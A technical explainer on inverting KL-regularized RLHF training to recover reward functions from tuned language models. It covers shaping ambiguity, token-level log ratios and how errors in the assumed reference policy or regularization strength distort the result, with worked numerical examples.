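# Recovering reward functions from RLHF-tuned language models by inverting KL-regularized training

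## How KL-regularized training turns a reward into a policy, and how to run it backwards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. People compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score any answer, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward. Someone who has only the finished model can observe its behaviour but not the reward, and reward recovery is the attempt to infer the reward from that behaviour. It belongs to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the older problem of inferring a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that presumably optimizes it. Recovering rewards is useful, according to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, because they can be used to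 predict future behaviour, possibly in a different environment.

For language models, the problem has an unusually simple solution in theory. RLHF normally penalizes the tuned model for drifting from an earlier model, and the form of that penalty yields a single formula linking the reward to the model that training should produce. An analyst can solve this formula for either the model or the reward, but it also contains the earlier model and the weight on the penalty. Even in the simplest case, where the analyst knows both, the formula does not fully determine the reward.

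### What training maximizes

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. Seen this way it is a policy, written π(y|x). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual RLHF pipeline in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on high-quality examples of the task, such as dialogue or summarization. They then sample pairs of responses from it, ask human labellers which of the two they prefer, and fit a reward model r(x,y) to the choices. The fit commonly rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a labeller picks y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ is the logistic function that maps any number to a probability. In the last phase, reinforcement learning changes the policy so as to maximize

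E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from π. The second term penalizes divergence from the reference policy π_ref, typically the fine-tuned model from which the last phase started. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), also over responses drawn from π. The regularization strength β sets the size of the penalty for a given divergence. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.

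Developers use the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what labellers compared, and because a policy trained without it may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) likewise describe it as a way to prevent degenerate output from over-optimizing the reward model.

A small example shows the trade-off. Suppose a user asks whether a shop will be open tomorrow, and the only possible responses are "No", "Yes, probably" and "Yes, certainly". The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The labellers liked confident good news, so the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Let β be 1. A policy that stays at the reference gets an average reward of 0.7 and has no KL penalty. A policy that always answers "Yes, certainly" gets a reward of 2 but has a penalty of log(1/0.2), about 1.61, for a net score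 of 0.39. The best policy is between these two.

### From reward to policy

Finding it takes a few lines of algebra, which Rafailov and colleagues set out in an appendix while crediting the result to earlier work. For one prompt, the objective is the average over π of r(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β.

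Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the first logarithm. That leaves the logarithm of π(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). The denominator is nearly a policy itself; it only fails to sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), repairs this and gives

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The quantity to minimize is now KL(π‖π_r) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the unique optimum is π = π_r. The objective's value there is β·log Z(x), which becomes useful once the response is broken into tokens.

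Training to the optimum, in other words, multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. In the example the numbers come out as follows, with Z = 2.793:

| Response | π_ref | Reward | π_ref·exp(r) | Tuned policy π | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| "Yes, probably" | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| "Yes, certainly" | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

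The tuned policy has an average reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, for a net of 1.03, well above both 0.7 and 0.39. With β = 10, the same rewards would hardly have changed the model's probabilities (0.465, 0.308, 0.227). With β = 0.1, the probability of "Yes, certainly" would have been more than 99.9 per cent.

### From policy back to reward

Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives the inversion:

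r(x,y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

An analyst who knows β and both probabilities can compute the first term for any response. The analyst can't compute the second term, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and depends on the unknown reward. But the second term is the same for all responses to a given prompt, so it cancels when their rewards are compared. In the table, the log ratios are exactly 1 apart, which matches the spacing of the original rewards because β = 1.

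The absolute level of the rewards cannot be recovered from the tuned policy. Rewards of 5, 6 and 7 would have produced the same policy, because they would have multiplied both Z and every entry in the fourth column by e⁵.

Rafailov and colleagues derived the inversion to train a policy without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), substitutes the formula into the Bradley–Terry model, where Z(x) cancels, and then fits the policy directly to the labellers' choices. The formula is now standard, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents the recovery of the reward from the optimal policy as a simple rearrangement. A developer using DPO chooses π_ref and β, but an analyst who later tries to recover the reward has to find out what they were.

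The DPO paper also shows exactly what the inversion can and cannot determine about the reward. It treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt. Equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. If π_ref gives every response a positive probability and β > 0, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the form β·log(π/π_ref) for some policy π, the one for which Z(x) = 1. In the example, this is (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973).

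That member is a convention, so a negative log ratio doesn't prove that the training reward counted against a response. "Yes, probably" earned a reward of 1, above the reference policy's average of 0.7, yet its log ratio is slightly negative. The log ratio is positive only when the reward exceeds β·log Z, an average that gives high rewards extra weight, so a response can beat the ordinary average and still become less likely. Whenever the two policies differ, the log ratio even has a negative mean over the reference policy's own responses, because that mean equals −KL(π_ref‖π), which is about −0.33 here. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity to explain why the log ratios of both preferred and rejected responses tend to fall during DPO training.

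How much the lost constant matters depends on where the reward came from. Comparisons between two responses to the same prompt don't determine the constant, so a reward model trained on them has an arbitrary level for each prompt, which developers often normalize. Losing the constant matters more when the reward has a meaningful zero. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, a prompt on which every response is correct and a prompt on which every response is wrong both leave the policy at the reference, so the inversion returns zero for both.

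The KL penalty makes the reward easier to recover. Without it (β = 0), the optimal policy in the example always answers "Yes, certainly", and it would do so for any reward that ranks this response highest, regardless of the margin. When β is above zero, the probabilities of the other responses also depend on how far their rewards fall below the highest. For this reason, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch work with regularized decision problems, which they call a better-posed setting for IRL.

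### One token at a time

So far we have treated a response as a single choice, but a language model generates it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When recovering the reward, the analyst can therefore compute a log ratio at every token, though these ratios are not necessarily rewards for individual words.

The standard description is a token-level decision process. The state s is the prompt plus the text so far, the action a is the next token, and the new state s′ is the old text with that token appended. The process stops at an end-of-text marker. A reward r(s,a) can arrive at any token, but in ordinary RLHF the reward model scores only the finished response, so the whole reward arrives with the last token. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log ratio is the sum of its token log ratios, and the penalties add up in the same way.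 Brown and colleagues note that optimizing over whole responses is the same problem as optimizing over tokens, as long as later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

Let V(s) be the most that the policy can still earn from state s on average, counting future rewards and subtracting future penalties, with V = 0 once the text has ended. Picking a token a in state s yields r(s,a) immediately and V(s′) afterwards. So the choice of the next token is another instance of the one-shot problem solved above, with r(s,a) + V(s′) in the place of the reward. Its solution is

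π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s)·exp((r(s,a) + V(s′))/β) / Z(s),

and its best value is β·log Z(s), which by definition is V(s). Taking logarithms gives the relation at the centre of *From r to Q*:

β·log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The token log ratio therefore combines the reward at that token with the change in V that the token causes. In the example, the first token is "No" or "Yes", each with reference probability 0.5. After "Yes" comes "probably" (0.6) or "certainly" (0.4), so the three answers keep their reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For simplicity, the last word also ends the text. Choosing "Yes" as the first token raises V from 1.027 to 1.523.

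| Token | Reward here | V after − V before | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0 | 0 − 1.027 | −1.027 |
| "Yes" | 0 | 1.523 − 1.027 | 0.496 |
| "probably" | 1 | 0 − 1.523 | −0.523 |
| "certainly" | 2 | 0 − 1.523 | 0.477 |

"Yes" has the highest log ratio of the four, although it received no reward. The log ratio for "Probably" is negative despite its reward of 1, because the better ending was still available at that point.

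Summing over a response clears this up. Each intermediate V enters once with a plus and once with a minus, so all of them cancel except the one at the start and the one at the end, and the latter is zero. What remains is

Σ β·log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = total reward − V(x),

where V(x) is the value of the bare prompt and equals β·log Z(x). This is the whole-response formula again. "Yes" and "probably" sum to −0.027, "Yes" and "certainly" to 0.973, as in the first table. Splitting the response into tokens has added detail about the policy without adding any information about the reward: the analyst still gets the total for each response, up to a constant per prompt.

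In *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025) sum the log ratios only up to an intermediate token. This partial sum gives the reward so far plus the value of continuing from there, minus V(x). Because V(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt, they can compare partial responses at the same step, and they use the comparison as an extra training signal for reasoning models. The partial sum is a sensible measure of whether a response is going well, but it does not separate the reward so far from the value of continuing.

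### Shaping

In the example, the whole reward came at the end of the response. Suppose the reward were instead 1 for "Yes", 0 for "probably" and 1 for "certainly". The three responses would still total 0, 1 and 2, so the tuned policy would be identical, and no one could tell from its token probabilities which of the two rewards was used.

This freedom is called shaping. In general, one can attach any number Φ(s) to each state, set it to zero at the end of the text, and replace the reward by

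r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The additions cancel along a response just as the values did, leaving only −Φ(x), which is the same for every response to the prompt. The second designer's scheme is the first designer's scheme shaped with Φ = 1 after "Yes" and 0 elsewhere. The token log ratios multiplied by β are also a shaped version of the reward, with Φ = V.

Φ must vanish at the end because different responses end in different final states. If Φ varied among those states, it would add different bonuses to different responses and could change which response is best.

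For text, the converse also holds: if two token-level rewards give the same totals up to a constant per prompt, they differ only by shaping. Each partial text has only one history, so the states form a tree, and the difference between the two rewards, summed along the path to each state, can serve as Φ.

An experiment in *From r to Q* suggests that token log ratios can locate the words that determine a response's quality. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a $38,000 job offer and inserted two errors, a salary of $250,000 and a management position. The log ratios stood out at the erroneous words and were roughly unchanged elsewhere. The paper shows only a few examples and presents them as qualitative evidence. The training labels applied only to whole summaries, so the log ratios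 do not show where the reward was given.

### One-to-one with Q-functions, not with policies

The first lemma of *From r to Q* establishes a one-to-one correspondence between rewards and Q-functions in the token-level process. It is easy to misquote as showing that each policy corresponds to only one reward.

A Q-function gives the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In that paper's convention, this total includes the reference term: Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β·log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′). The optimal policy is exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β). We can compute Q from a reward by working backwards from the ends of the texts, and we can recover the reward from Q by computing V and solving the equation for r. Two different rewards cannot share a Q-function. At the point nearest the end of a text where the rewards differ, everything afterwards is the same, so their Q values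 must differ. This argument depends on the tree structure of text, in which no state recurs.

A policy contains less information than a Q-function. A language model produces a number called a logit for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit in a state changes Q but not the probabilities. In the example, raising the Q-values of "probably" and "certainly" by 1 doesn't change the policy, but it raises the rewards for those words to 2 and 3. If the Q-value of "Yes" stays the same, its reward falls from 0 to −1. The total rewards are unchanged, so this is shaping again.

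An analyst can't determine the constants from the raw logits, even with access to the model's weights. The training objective depends only on probabilities, so nothing in it pushes the constants towards the values that match the designer's reward.

A second consequence is that any language model is optimal for some reward, because any set of logits can be read as a Q-function. Wu and colleagues stress that this is true whatever objective produced the model, and they build their method on it. The inversion therefore always returns a reward function for which the chosen "tuned" model is exactly optimal, even when neither of the two models was trained by reinforcement learning. Recovering a reward this way is not evidence that training used anything like it.

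### What the identifiability theorems establish

Identifiability concerns how much of the reward the optimal behaviour determines. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study it for decision problems with finitely many states and actions and an entropy bonus, which rewards keeping the policy spread out. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they show that, under certain conditions, observing the optimal policy in two sufficiently different environments identifies the reward up to a constant. "Sufficiently different" rules out the case in which one shaping in the first environment and another in the second lead to the same reward. In text generation, the next state always comes from appending the chosen token, so a second environment of this kind is not readily available.

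*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives the sharpest result for a single environment, extending earlier results from finite problems to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. For a process with a fixed number of steps, bounded rewards and an entropy bonus of weight β > 0, two rewards have the same optimal policy exactly when they differ by shaping, with the final Φ equal to zero. If the two policies need only generate the same behaviour with probability 1, the rewards may also differ on situations that an optimal policy reaches with probability zero. The extra generality makes no difference for text of bounded length, which has finitely many states, but the result still matters there because "exactly when" rules out any further ambiguity.

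The theorem assumes an entropy bonus, whereas RLHF penalizes divergence from a reference policy. The penalty term −β·KL(π‖π_ref) equals β times the entropy of π plus the average of β·log π_ref under π, so RLHF with reward r is the same problem as entropy-regularized training with reward r + β·log π_ref. The tuned policy determines this sum up to shaping, and the analyst must subtract β·log π_ref to recover r to the same extent. The subtraction is exact if the analyst uses the correct reference policy and β. Otherwise, it leaves an error that in general is not shaping.

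Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also study how many observations are needed to infer the reward when the analyst sees samples of behaviour rather than the probabilities. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the analyst knows both the features and β, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n observed trajectories, ignoring differences in the weights that no data could reveal. This rate is as fast as one can reasonably hope for.

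### The conditions behind the clean result

Shaping is the only remaining ambiguity if the analyst knows π_ref and β, every response has positive probability under π_ref, and training reached its optimum. Positive probability is the mildest of these requirements. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, the tuned policy does too, however high the reward, so that reward can't be recovered from the tuned policy. Softmax avoids this problem in theory by giving every token some probability, but an analyst who works from samples may never see a very unlikely response.

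It is harder to assume that training reaches the optimum. The derivation allows π to be any distribution, but a real model is a network with limited capacity, trained for a limited time. The derivation also covers only the training prompts. On other prompts, the log ratio reflects how the network generalized, and no reward determined it directly.

In at least one experiment, ordinary RLHF stopped short of the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to write film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and compared how much reward different methods achieved for a given KL divergence from the reference. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, did worse than DPO throughout, even with access to the true reward. An optimal policy has the highest reward attainable at its KL divergence from the reference, so those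 PPO policies were not optimal for any β. The models were small and the task was simple, and a well-tuned modern run may come closer. If a policy falls short of the optimum, the inversion returns a reward for which that policy would have been optimal, not the reward the developers used.

Some training methods have a different optimum from π_r, whose derivation assumes that the objective is linear in the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that normalizing these scores makes the objective non-linear in the expected reward.

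## What a wrong reference policy or a wrong strength does to the recovered reward

To run the inversion, an analyst has to put in a reference policy and a value of β. For someone outside the company that trained the model, both are often guesses. Write the guesses as π̂_ref and β̂. The analyst then computes the recovered reward

r̂(x,y) = β̂·log(π(y|x)/π̂_ref(y|x)).

Suppose training reached its optimum under the true reference and the true β. Then log π(y|x) equals log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x), and substituting this into the analyst's formula gives

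r̂(x,y) = (β̂/β)·r(x,y) + β̂·log(π_ref(y|x)/π̂_ref(y|x)) − β̂·log Z(x).

The first term is the true reward on a different scale. The middle term, the reference error term, depends only on the two reference policies and β̂, so it would be there even if the developers had rewarded nothing. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, and even an analyst with perfect information can't determine it.

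Because β̂ multiplies all three terms, the guessed strength never affects which of two responses gets the higher recovered reward, even if the reference is wrong. The true β does affect this, because dividing the formula by β̂ leaves r/β alongside log(π_ref/π̂_ref). If the developers used a large β, the reward changed the model only slightly, and a small error in the reference can outweigh that change.

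### A wrong strength changes the units

If the reference policy is right but the assumed strength β̂ differs from the true strength β, the recovered reward is (β̂/β)·r plus a constant per prompt. In the shop example, where β was 1, an analyst who assumes 3 recovers gaps of 3 between neighbouring answers instead of 1. "Yes, certainly" still comes first and "No" last, and the two gaps are still equal. The wrong strength therefore doesn't change any conclusion that depends only on the order of the responses or on the ratio of two gaps.

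The scale matters once the analyst combines the recovered reward with another reward. Suppose the analyst subtracts 1.5 from the reward of "Yes, certainly" to discourage overconfidence. With the true rewards, this leaves 0, 1 and 0.5, so the hedged answer scores highest. With rewards three times too large, it leaves 0, 3 and 4.5, so the confident answer still scores highest.

The inflated rewards also affect further training. If the analyst trains a new model on them from the right reference, with a penalty weight of 1, the probability of "Yes, certainly" rises from 53 to 93 per cent. A penalty weight of 3 would cancel the inflation and reproduce the original model.

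Comparisons between models are just as sensitive to the assumed β. If two developers use the same reward but set β to 0.1 and 0.5, the log ratios of the first developer's model are five times as large at the optimum. An analyst who applies one β̂ to both models would wrongly conclude that the first developer cared five times as much about the same things.

If β varied between prompts, no single factor can correct the recovered reward. It still ranks the responses to each prompt correctly, but its scale differs from prompt to prompt. For example, if one prompt was trained with β = 0.5 and another with β = 2, a change to the model that gains 1 unit of true reward on the first and loses 2 on the second is a net loss of 1. An analyst who uses β̂ = 1 for both sees a gain of 2 and a loss of 1, which looks like a net improvement.

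The effective β can vary between prompts even if developers don't vary it on purpose. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as normalizing rewards within each prompt's group of responses. Dividing by the spread of those rewards stretches small differences on some prompts and compresses large ones on others, roughly as a different β for each prompt would.

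### A wrong reference adds a reward of its own

The reference error term can look like shaping, because it too spreads over the tokens of a response. At each token it equals β̂·log(π_ref(a|s)/π̂_ref(a|s)), and along a response these amounts add up to β̂·log(π_ref(y|x)/π̂_ref(y|x)). Shaping changes the total by the same amount for every response to a prompt. If the reference error term did so too, there would be a constant c(x) such that

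π_ref(y|x) = exp(c(x)/β̂)·π̂_ref(y|x) for every response y.

Any mistake about the reference policy on a prompt changes the relative rewards of at least two responses. The relative rewards would all stay the same only if the assumed and true reference policies differed by a constant factor across responses. Since both policies sum to 1 over all responses, that factor must be 1, which makes them identical.

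An analyst who knows that the developers scored only finished responses can rule out shaping, apart from the constant per prompt, but can't rule out the reference error term. The whole sum could just as well be a score for the finished response.

The error can turn the true order around. Suppose the analyst of the shop model has the right β but believes that the reference policy was (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) instead of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Subtracting log Z, which is 1.027, from the sum of the true reward and the error gives the recovered reward:

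| Response | True reward | log(π_ref/π̂_ref) | Sum | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0 | 1.609 | 1.609 | 0.58 |
| "Yes, probably" | 1 | 0.405 | 1.405 | 0.38 |
| "Yes, certainly" | 2 | −1.253 | 0.747 | −0.28 |

The model started out more likely to say "No" than "Yes, certainly", and training pushed it towards confident answers until "Yes, certainly" was about three times as likely as "No". The analyst wrongly thinks that "Yes, certainly" started out seven times as likely, so training seems to have discouraged overconfidence.

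The recovered reward reverses the true order of two responses when the analyst overstates the initial odds of the better one by a factor of more than exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their true rewards. In the table, the analyst overstates the odds of "Yes, certainly" against "No" by a factor of 17.5, which exceeds the threshold of e², about 7.4. If the developers had used β = 10, the threshold would have been only 1.22.

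Some wrong reference policies only rescale the recovered reward. If π̂_ref is proportional to π_ref·exp(c·r/β) for some c below 1, the recovered reward is (1 − c) times what it would have been with the right reference, up to a constant. This may happen when an analyst mistakes a checkpoint from halfway through the training run for its starting point, provided that training moved the model through policies of this form. If c is above 1, as it might be when the assumed reference is a model trained longer on the same reward, the recovered reward reverses every preference. There is no reason to expect a base model from another developer to have this form.

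### The error grows with length

Real responses are often hundreds of tokens long, and the reference error adds up over all of them. Suppose the true reference gives the tokens of a 400-token response an average log-probability 0.05 nats higher than the assumed reference does. (A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, and 0.05 nats is about 5 per cent more probability per token.) The total difference is 20 nats, which with β̂ = 0.1 adds 2 units to the recovered reward, as large as the gap between the best and worst answers in the shop example.

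A 100-token response with the same average gap receives 0.5 units. The recovered reward would therefore favor the longer response by 1.5 units, although the developers may not have rewarded length.

A spurious bonus for length is more likely than a spurious penalty. Averaged over the tuned model's own responses, the reference error term equals

β̂·(KL(π‖π̂_ref) − KL(π‖π_ref)).

Assuming the wrong reference policy adds an error to the recovered reward. Averaged over the tuned model's responses, this error is positive whenever the tuned model is closer in KL divergence to its true starting point than to the assumed one. A positive error is likely if the analyst picked an unrelated model, and it tends to grow as responses get longer.

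Errors without a consistent direction also accumulate, though more slowly. If they were independent across tokens, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, their sum over 400 tokens would have a standard deviation of 10 nats, or 1 reward unit at β̂ = 0.1. The true reward doesn't accumulate this way, because an ordinary reward model scores a finished response once. Dividing the recovered reward by the number of tokens doesn't fix the problem, because it would also shrink the true rewards of long responses.

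### Leaving the reference out

An analyst who knows nothing about the reference policy might treat β̂·log π as the reward. This assumes a uniform reference, in which every response was equally likely before training. The error term is then β̂·log π_ref plus a constant, so the recovered reward includes a bonus for responses to which the reference policy already gave high probability, such as those with grammatical sentences or common opinions. In the shop example, the order happens to stay the same, but the gaps shrink from 1 and 1 to 0.49 and 0.59.

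Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) derive the same algebra in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, a study of methods that steer a model while it generates text. They show that adding a multiple of the reference's log-probability to the reward is equivalent to keeping the reward and raising the reference policy to a power α, then rescaling it to sum to 1. A power above 1 concentrates the reference further on its most likely responses, and a power of 0 makes it uniform. An analyst therefore can't tell from the tuned policy alone whether the developers rewarded typical text or started from a model that already concentrated on it. An analyst who has the right reference model but assumes the wrong sampling temperature also makes an error of this form.

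The same dependence also matters to developers. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the KL penalty passes the reference policy's bias on to the tuned model, even if the reward represents human preferences perfectly. In their example of biased preferences, people prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30, but a model prefers them by 90 to 10. If β is 1 and the reward matches the people's preferences, a reference policy that favours apples by a little under four to one would produce this result. An analyst who left out the reference policy would attribute the whole 90 to 10 preference to the reward.

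### With a free reference, any reward fits

If nothing is known about the reference policy, the analyst can always set π̂_ref = π. The log ratio is then zero everywhere, and so is the recovered reward. This choice fits every model perfectly and amounts to assuming that training changed nothing.

Other choices fit equally well. For any reward r* that the analyst would like to find, the reference

π̂_ref(y|x) ∝ π(y|x)·exp(−r*(x,y)/β̂)

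makes the inversion return r*, up to a constant per prompt. To argue that the developers of the shop model rewarded "No" with 2, "Yes, probably" with 1 and "Yes, certainly" with 0, one need only claim that the model started out at about (0.04, 0.16, 0.80).

Testing whether the model is optimal for the recovered reward can't reveal a wrong reference policy, because the inversion guarantees that the model is optimal with any reference that gives every response some probability.

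*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general result about inferring what people want from what they do. It explains a person's behaviour by a reward and a planner, where a planner is any function that turns a reward into a policy and so contains all the person's rationality and biases. For every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward is.

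In RLHF, training from π̂_ref with strength β̂ replaces the planner. This class is much narrower than the one Armstrong and Mindermann allow, because such training always uses the same formula to turn a reward into a policy. Even so, the reward remains completely ambiguous if the reference policy is unconstrained.

Some of their degenerate explanations have close counterparts in RLHF. They pair a planner that ignores the reward with a reward of zero, which corresponds to setting π̂_ref = π. They also pair a planner that greedily takes the best immediate action with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does. Assuming a uniform reference similarly attributes all the model's tendencies to the reward. They also reverse both the greedy planner and its reward, which would correspond to training that minimized the reward. An analyst can safely rule this out by requiring β̂ to be positive.

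Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out such contrived explanations, because the degenerate ones are among the simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the explanation. One can compute the policy from any explanation, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy, and a degenerate explanation adds almost nothing to the policy. The argument is only partly formal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language, but it carries over to language models. "This model and no reward" takes hardly any more description than the model alone, whereas the true explanation has to specify an earlier model and a reward.

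Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that someone who acts on a reward inferred in this way can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one. They conclude that inferring human preferences requires assumptions that can't come from observing behaviour alone. The situation is better for a language model because its reference policy was a particular set of weights, which an analyst may be able to identify.

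### What another divergence would change

The reference error term has its simple form because of the KL penalty. KL belongs to a family called f-divergences, which measure the difference between two policies by averaging f(π/π_ref) over the reference policy's responses, where f is a convex function. If developers used another member of the family, with a strictly convex f, setting the derivative of the objective to zero would give

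r(x,y) = β·f′(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a constant per prompt

for every response that keeps a positive probability. KL corresponds to f(u) = u·log u, whose derivative is log u + 1, and this brings back the usual inversion. With f(u) = (u − 1)²/2, the reward would instead be proportional to the probability ratio itself. The ratios in the shop example are 0.36, 0.97 and 2.65, so with β = 1 the gaps would be 0.62 and 1.67, where KL gives 1 and 1.

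An analyst who has the right reference but assumes the wrong divergence still gets the responses in the right order, because f′ always increases, but gets their spacing wrong. A wrong reference can still change the order. Whatever the function f, the recovered order is the order of π/π̂_ref, so assuming (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) for the shop model's policy gives the same reversed order under every such divergence. With KL, the error is at least a separate term added to the true reward.

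This agrees with Xiao and colleagues' report that replacing KL with a general f-divergence doesn't remove the bias from the reference policy. They propose instead rewarding the negative log-probability of each response, which on average is an entropy bonus. The optimal policy then depends only on the reward, so an analyst could invert it without knowing the reference policy. But to make the method work on text, they had to restrict it to responses that resemble natural language, so the analyst would need to know which responses the developers included.

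### Which mistakes the general theorems tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study wrong assumptions in IRL more generally. In their setup, an analyst assumes one rule for how rewards lead to behaviour, while the observed agent follows another. The analyst chooses a reward that would have produced the observed policy under the assumed rule. Skalse and Abate call the assumed rule robust if the recovered reward is equivalent to the true one, whatever the true reward was. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, exact knowledge of the agent's policy, and an assumed rule that can produce any policy the agent might show.

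The rule most similar to RLHF is reward maximization with an entropy bonus. Under this rule, assuming the wrong weight on the bonus is the only mistake that leaves the ranking of policies correct. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds that the ranking is still correct even if the true weight depended on the reward in an unknown way. Both results fit the formula above, in which a wrong β̂ only rescales the reward.

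Their analysis doesn't cover other penalties directly, but it has a clear consequence for KL, because an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference. If the reward is zero, KL-regularized training leaves the model at π_ref, whereas an entropy bonus of any weight leads to the uniform policy. An analyst who assumes an entropy bonus when the developers used a KL penalty with a non-uniform reference is therefore wrong about more than the weight, and the theorem does not cover that error.

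The 2022 paper finds more tolerance for error when the analyst assumes Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action increases exponentially with its long-run value. The recovered reward then has the right optimal policies as long as the agent takes the best actions most often and every other action at least sometimes. A tuned language model may well violate this condition. With β = 10, the shop model still says "No" most often, 46.5 per cent of the time, although that answer has the lowest reward. If the analyst instead assumes that the agent is strictly optimal, any mistake in that assumption can make the recovered reward wrong.

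Skalse and Abate also explain why mistakes about scale should be harmless for many other rules. Suppose that multiplying a reward by a positive number never changed the policy. Shrinking any reward towards zero would then leave the policy unchanged, so under a continuous rule every reward would produce the same policy as a reward of zero. If a continuous rule's policy depends on the reward at all, it must therefore depend on the reward's size. For such a rule, we would expect a wrong assumption about sensitivity to affect only the size of the recovered reward.

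Mistakes about how the environment works or about the discount factor (which sets how much less a later reward counts) are much more serious. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate use a distance between rewards that ignores shaping and scale. The distance is at most 1, and it is 0 if two rewards rank all policies alike. They prove that an arbitrarily small mistake about the environment or the discount factor can lead to a distance of 0.5, which they describe as very large.

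For plain text, an analyst can usually avoid mistakes about the transition dynamics and the discount factor. Each step only appends the chosen token, and the inversion is derived without discounting. If developers did discount, the effect would depend on length. A factor of 0.999 per token would reduce a reward that arrives after 400 tokens to 67 per cent of its value. Models that use tools are harder to analyse because the next state also depends on what the tool returns.

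The same paper contains an even more pessimistic result about small errors in the observed policy. For any continuous rule, two policies can be almost identical while the rewards behind them are as far apart as the distance allows. In the shop example with β = 100, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 produce nearly the same policy as rewards of 0, −1 and −2, with probabilities that differ by less than one percentage point for every answer. A tiny error in measuring these probabilities could make the analyst confuse a reward with its opposite.

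This theorem is severe partly because its distance measure ignores the size of rewards. The inversion is more stable when error is measured in absolute terms. If the assumed reference's log-probabilities for whole responses are never off by more than δ, the recovered reward gap between two responses is off by at most 2β̂δ, apart from any rescaling. An error of that size is tolerable if the true gap is large, but serious if it is small. Skalse and Abate suggest that weaker distance measures, or limits on which rewards are possible, might soften their results.

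Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion under stronger assumptions. They also begin with a negative theorem. When actions are continuous, an assumed model of behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the true one, measured by KL divergence in every state, and the squared error in the inferred reward parameters can still be more than half the largest possible. The construction is adversarial because it distorts behaviour at exactly the actions in the analyst's data.

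The theorem doesn't apply directly to text, which is discrete, but a similar problem arises because any single long response is so improbable. Suppose the true reference gives a response a probability of 10⁻²¹ and the assumed reference gives it 10⁻³⁰. This difference adds almost nothing to the KL divergence between the two references, but it makes the log ratio for that response wrong by 20.7 nats, or about 2 reward units at β̂ = 0.1. A reference that is close to the true one on average can therefore be badly wrong about the response the analyst is examining.

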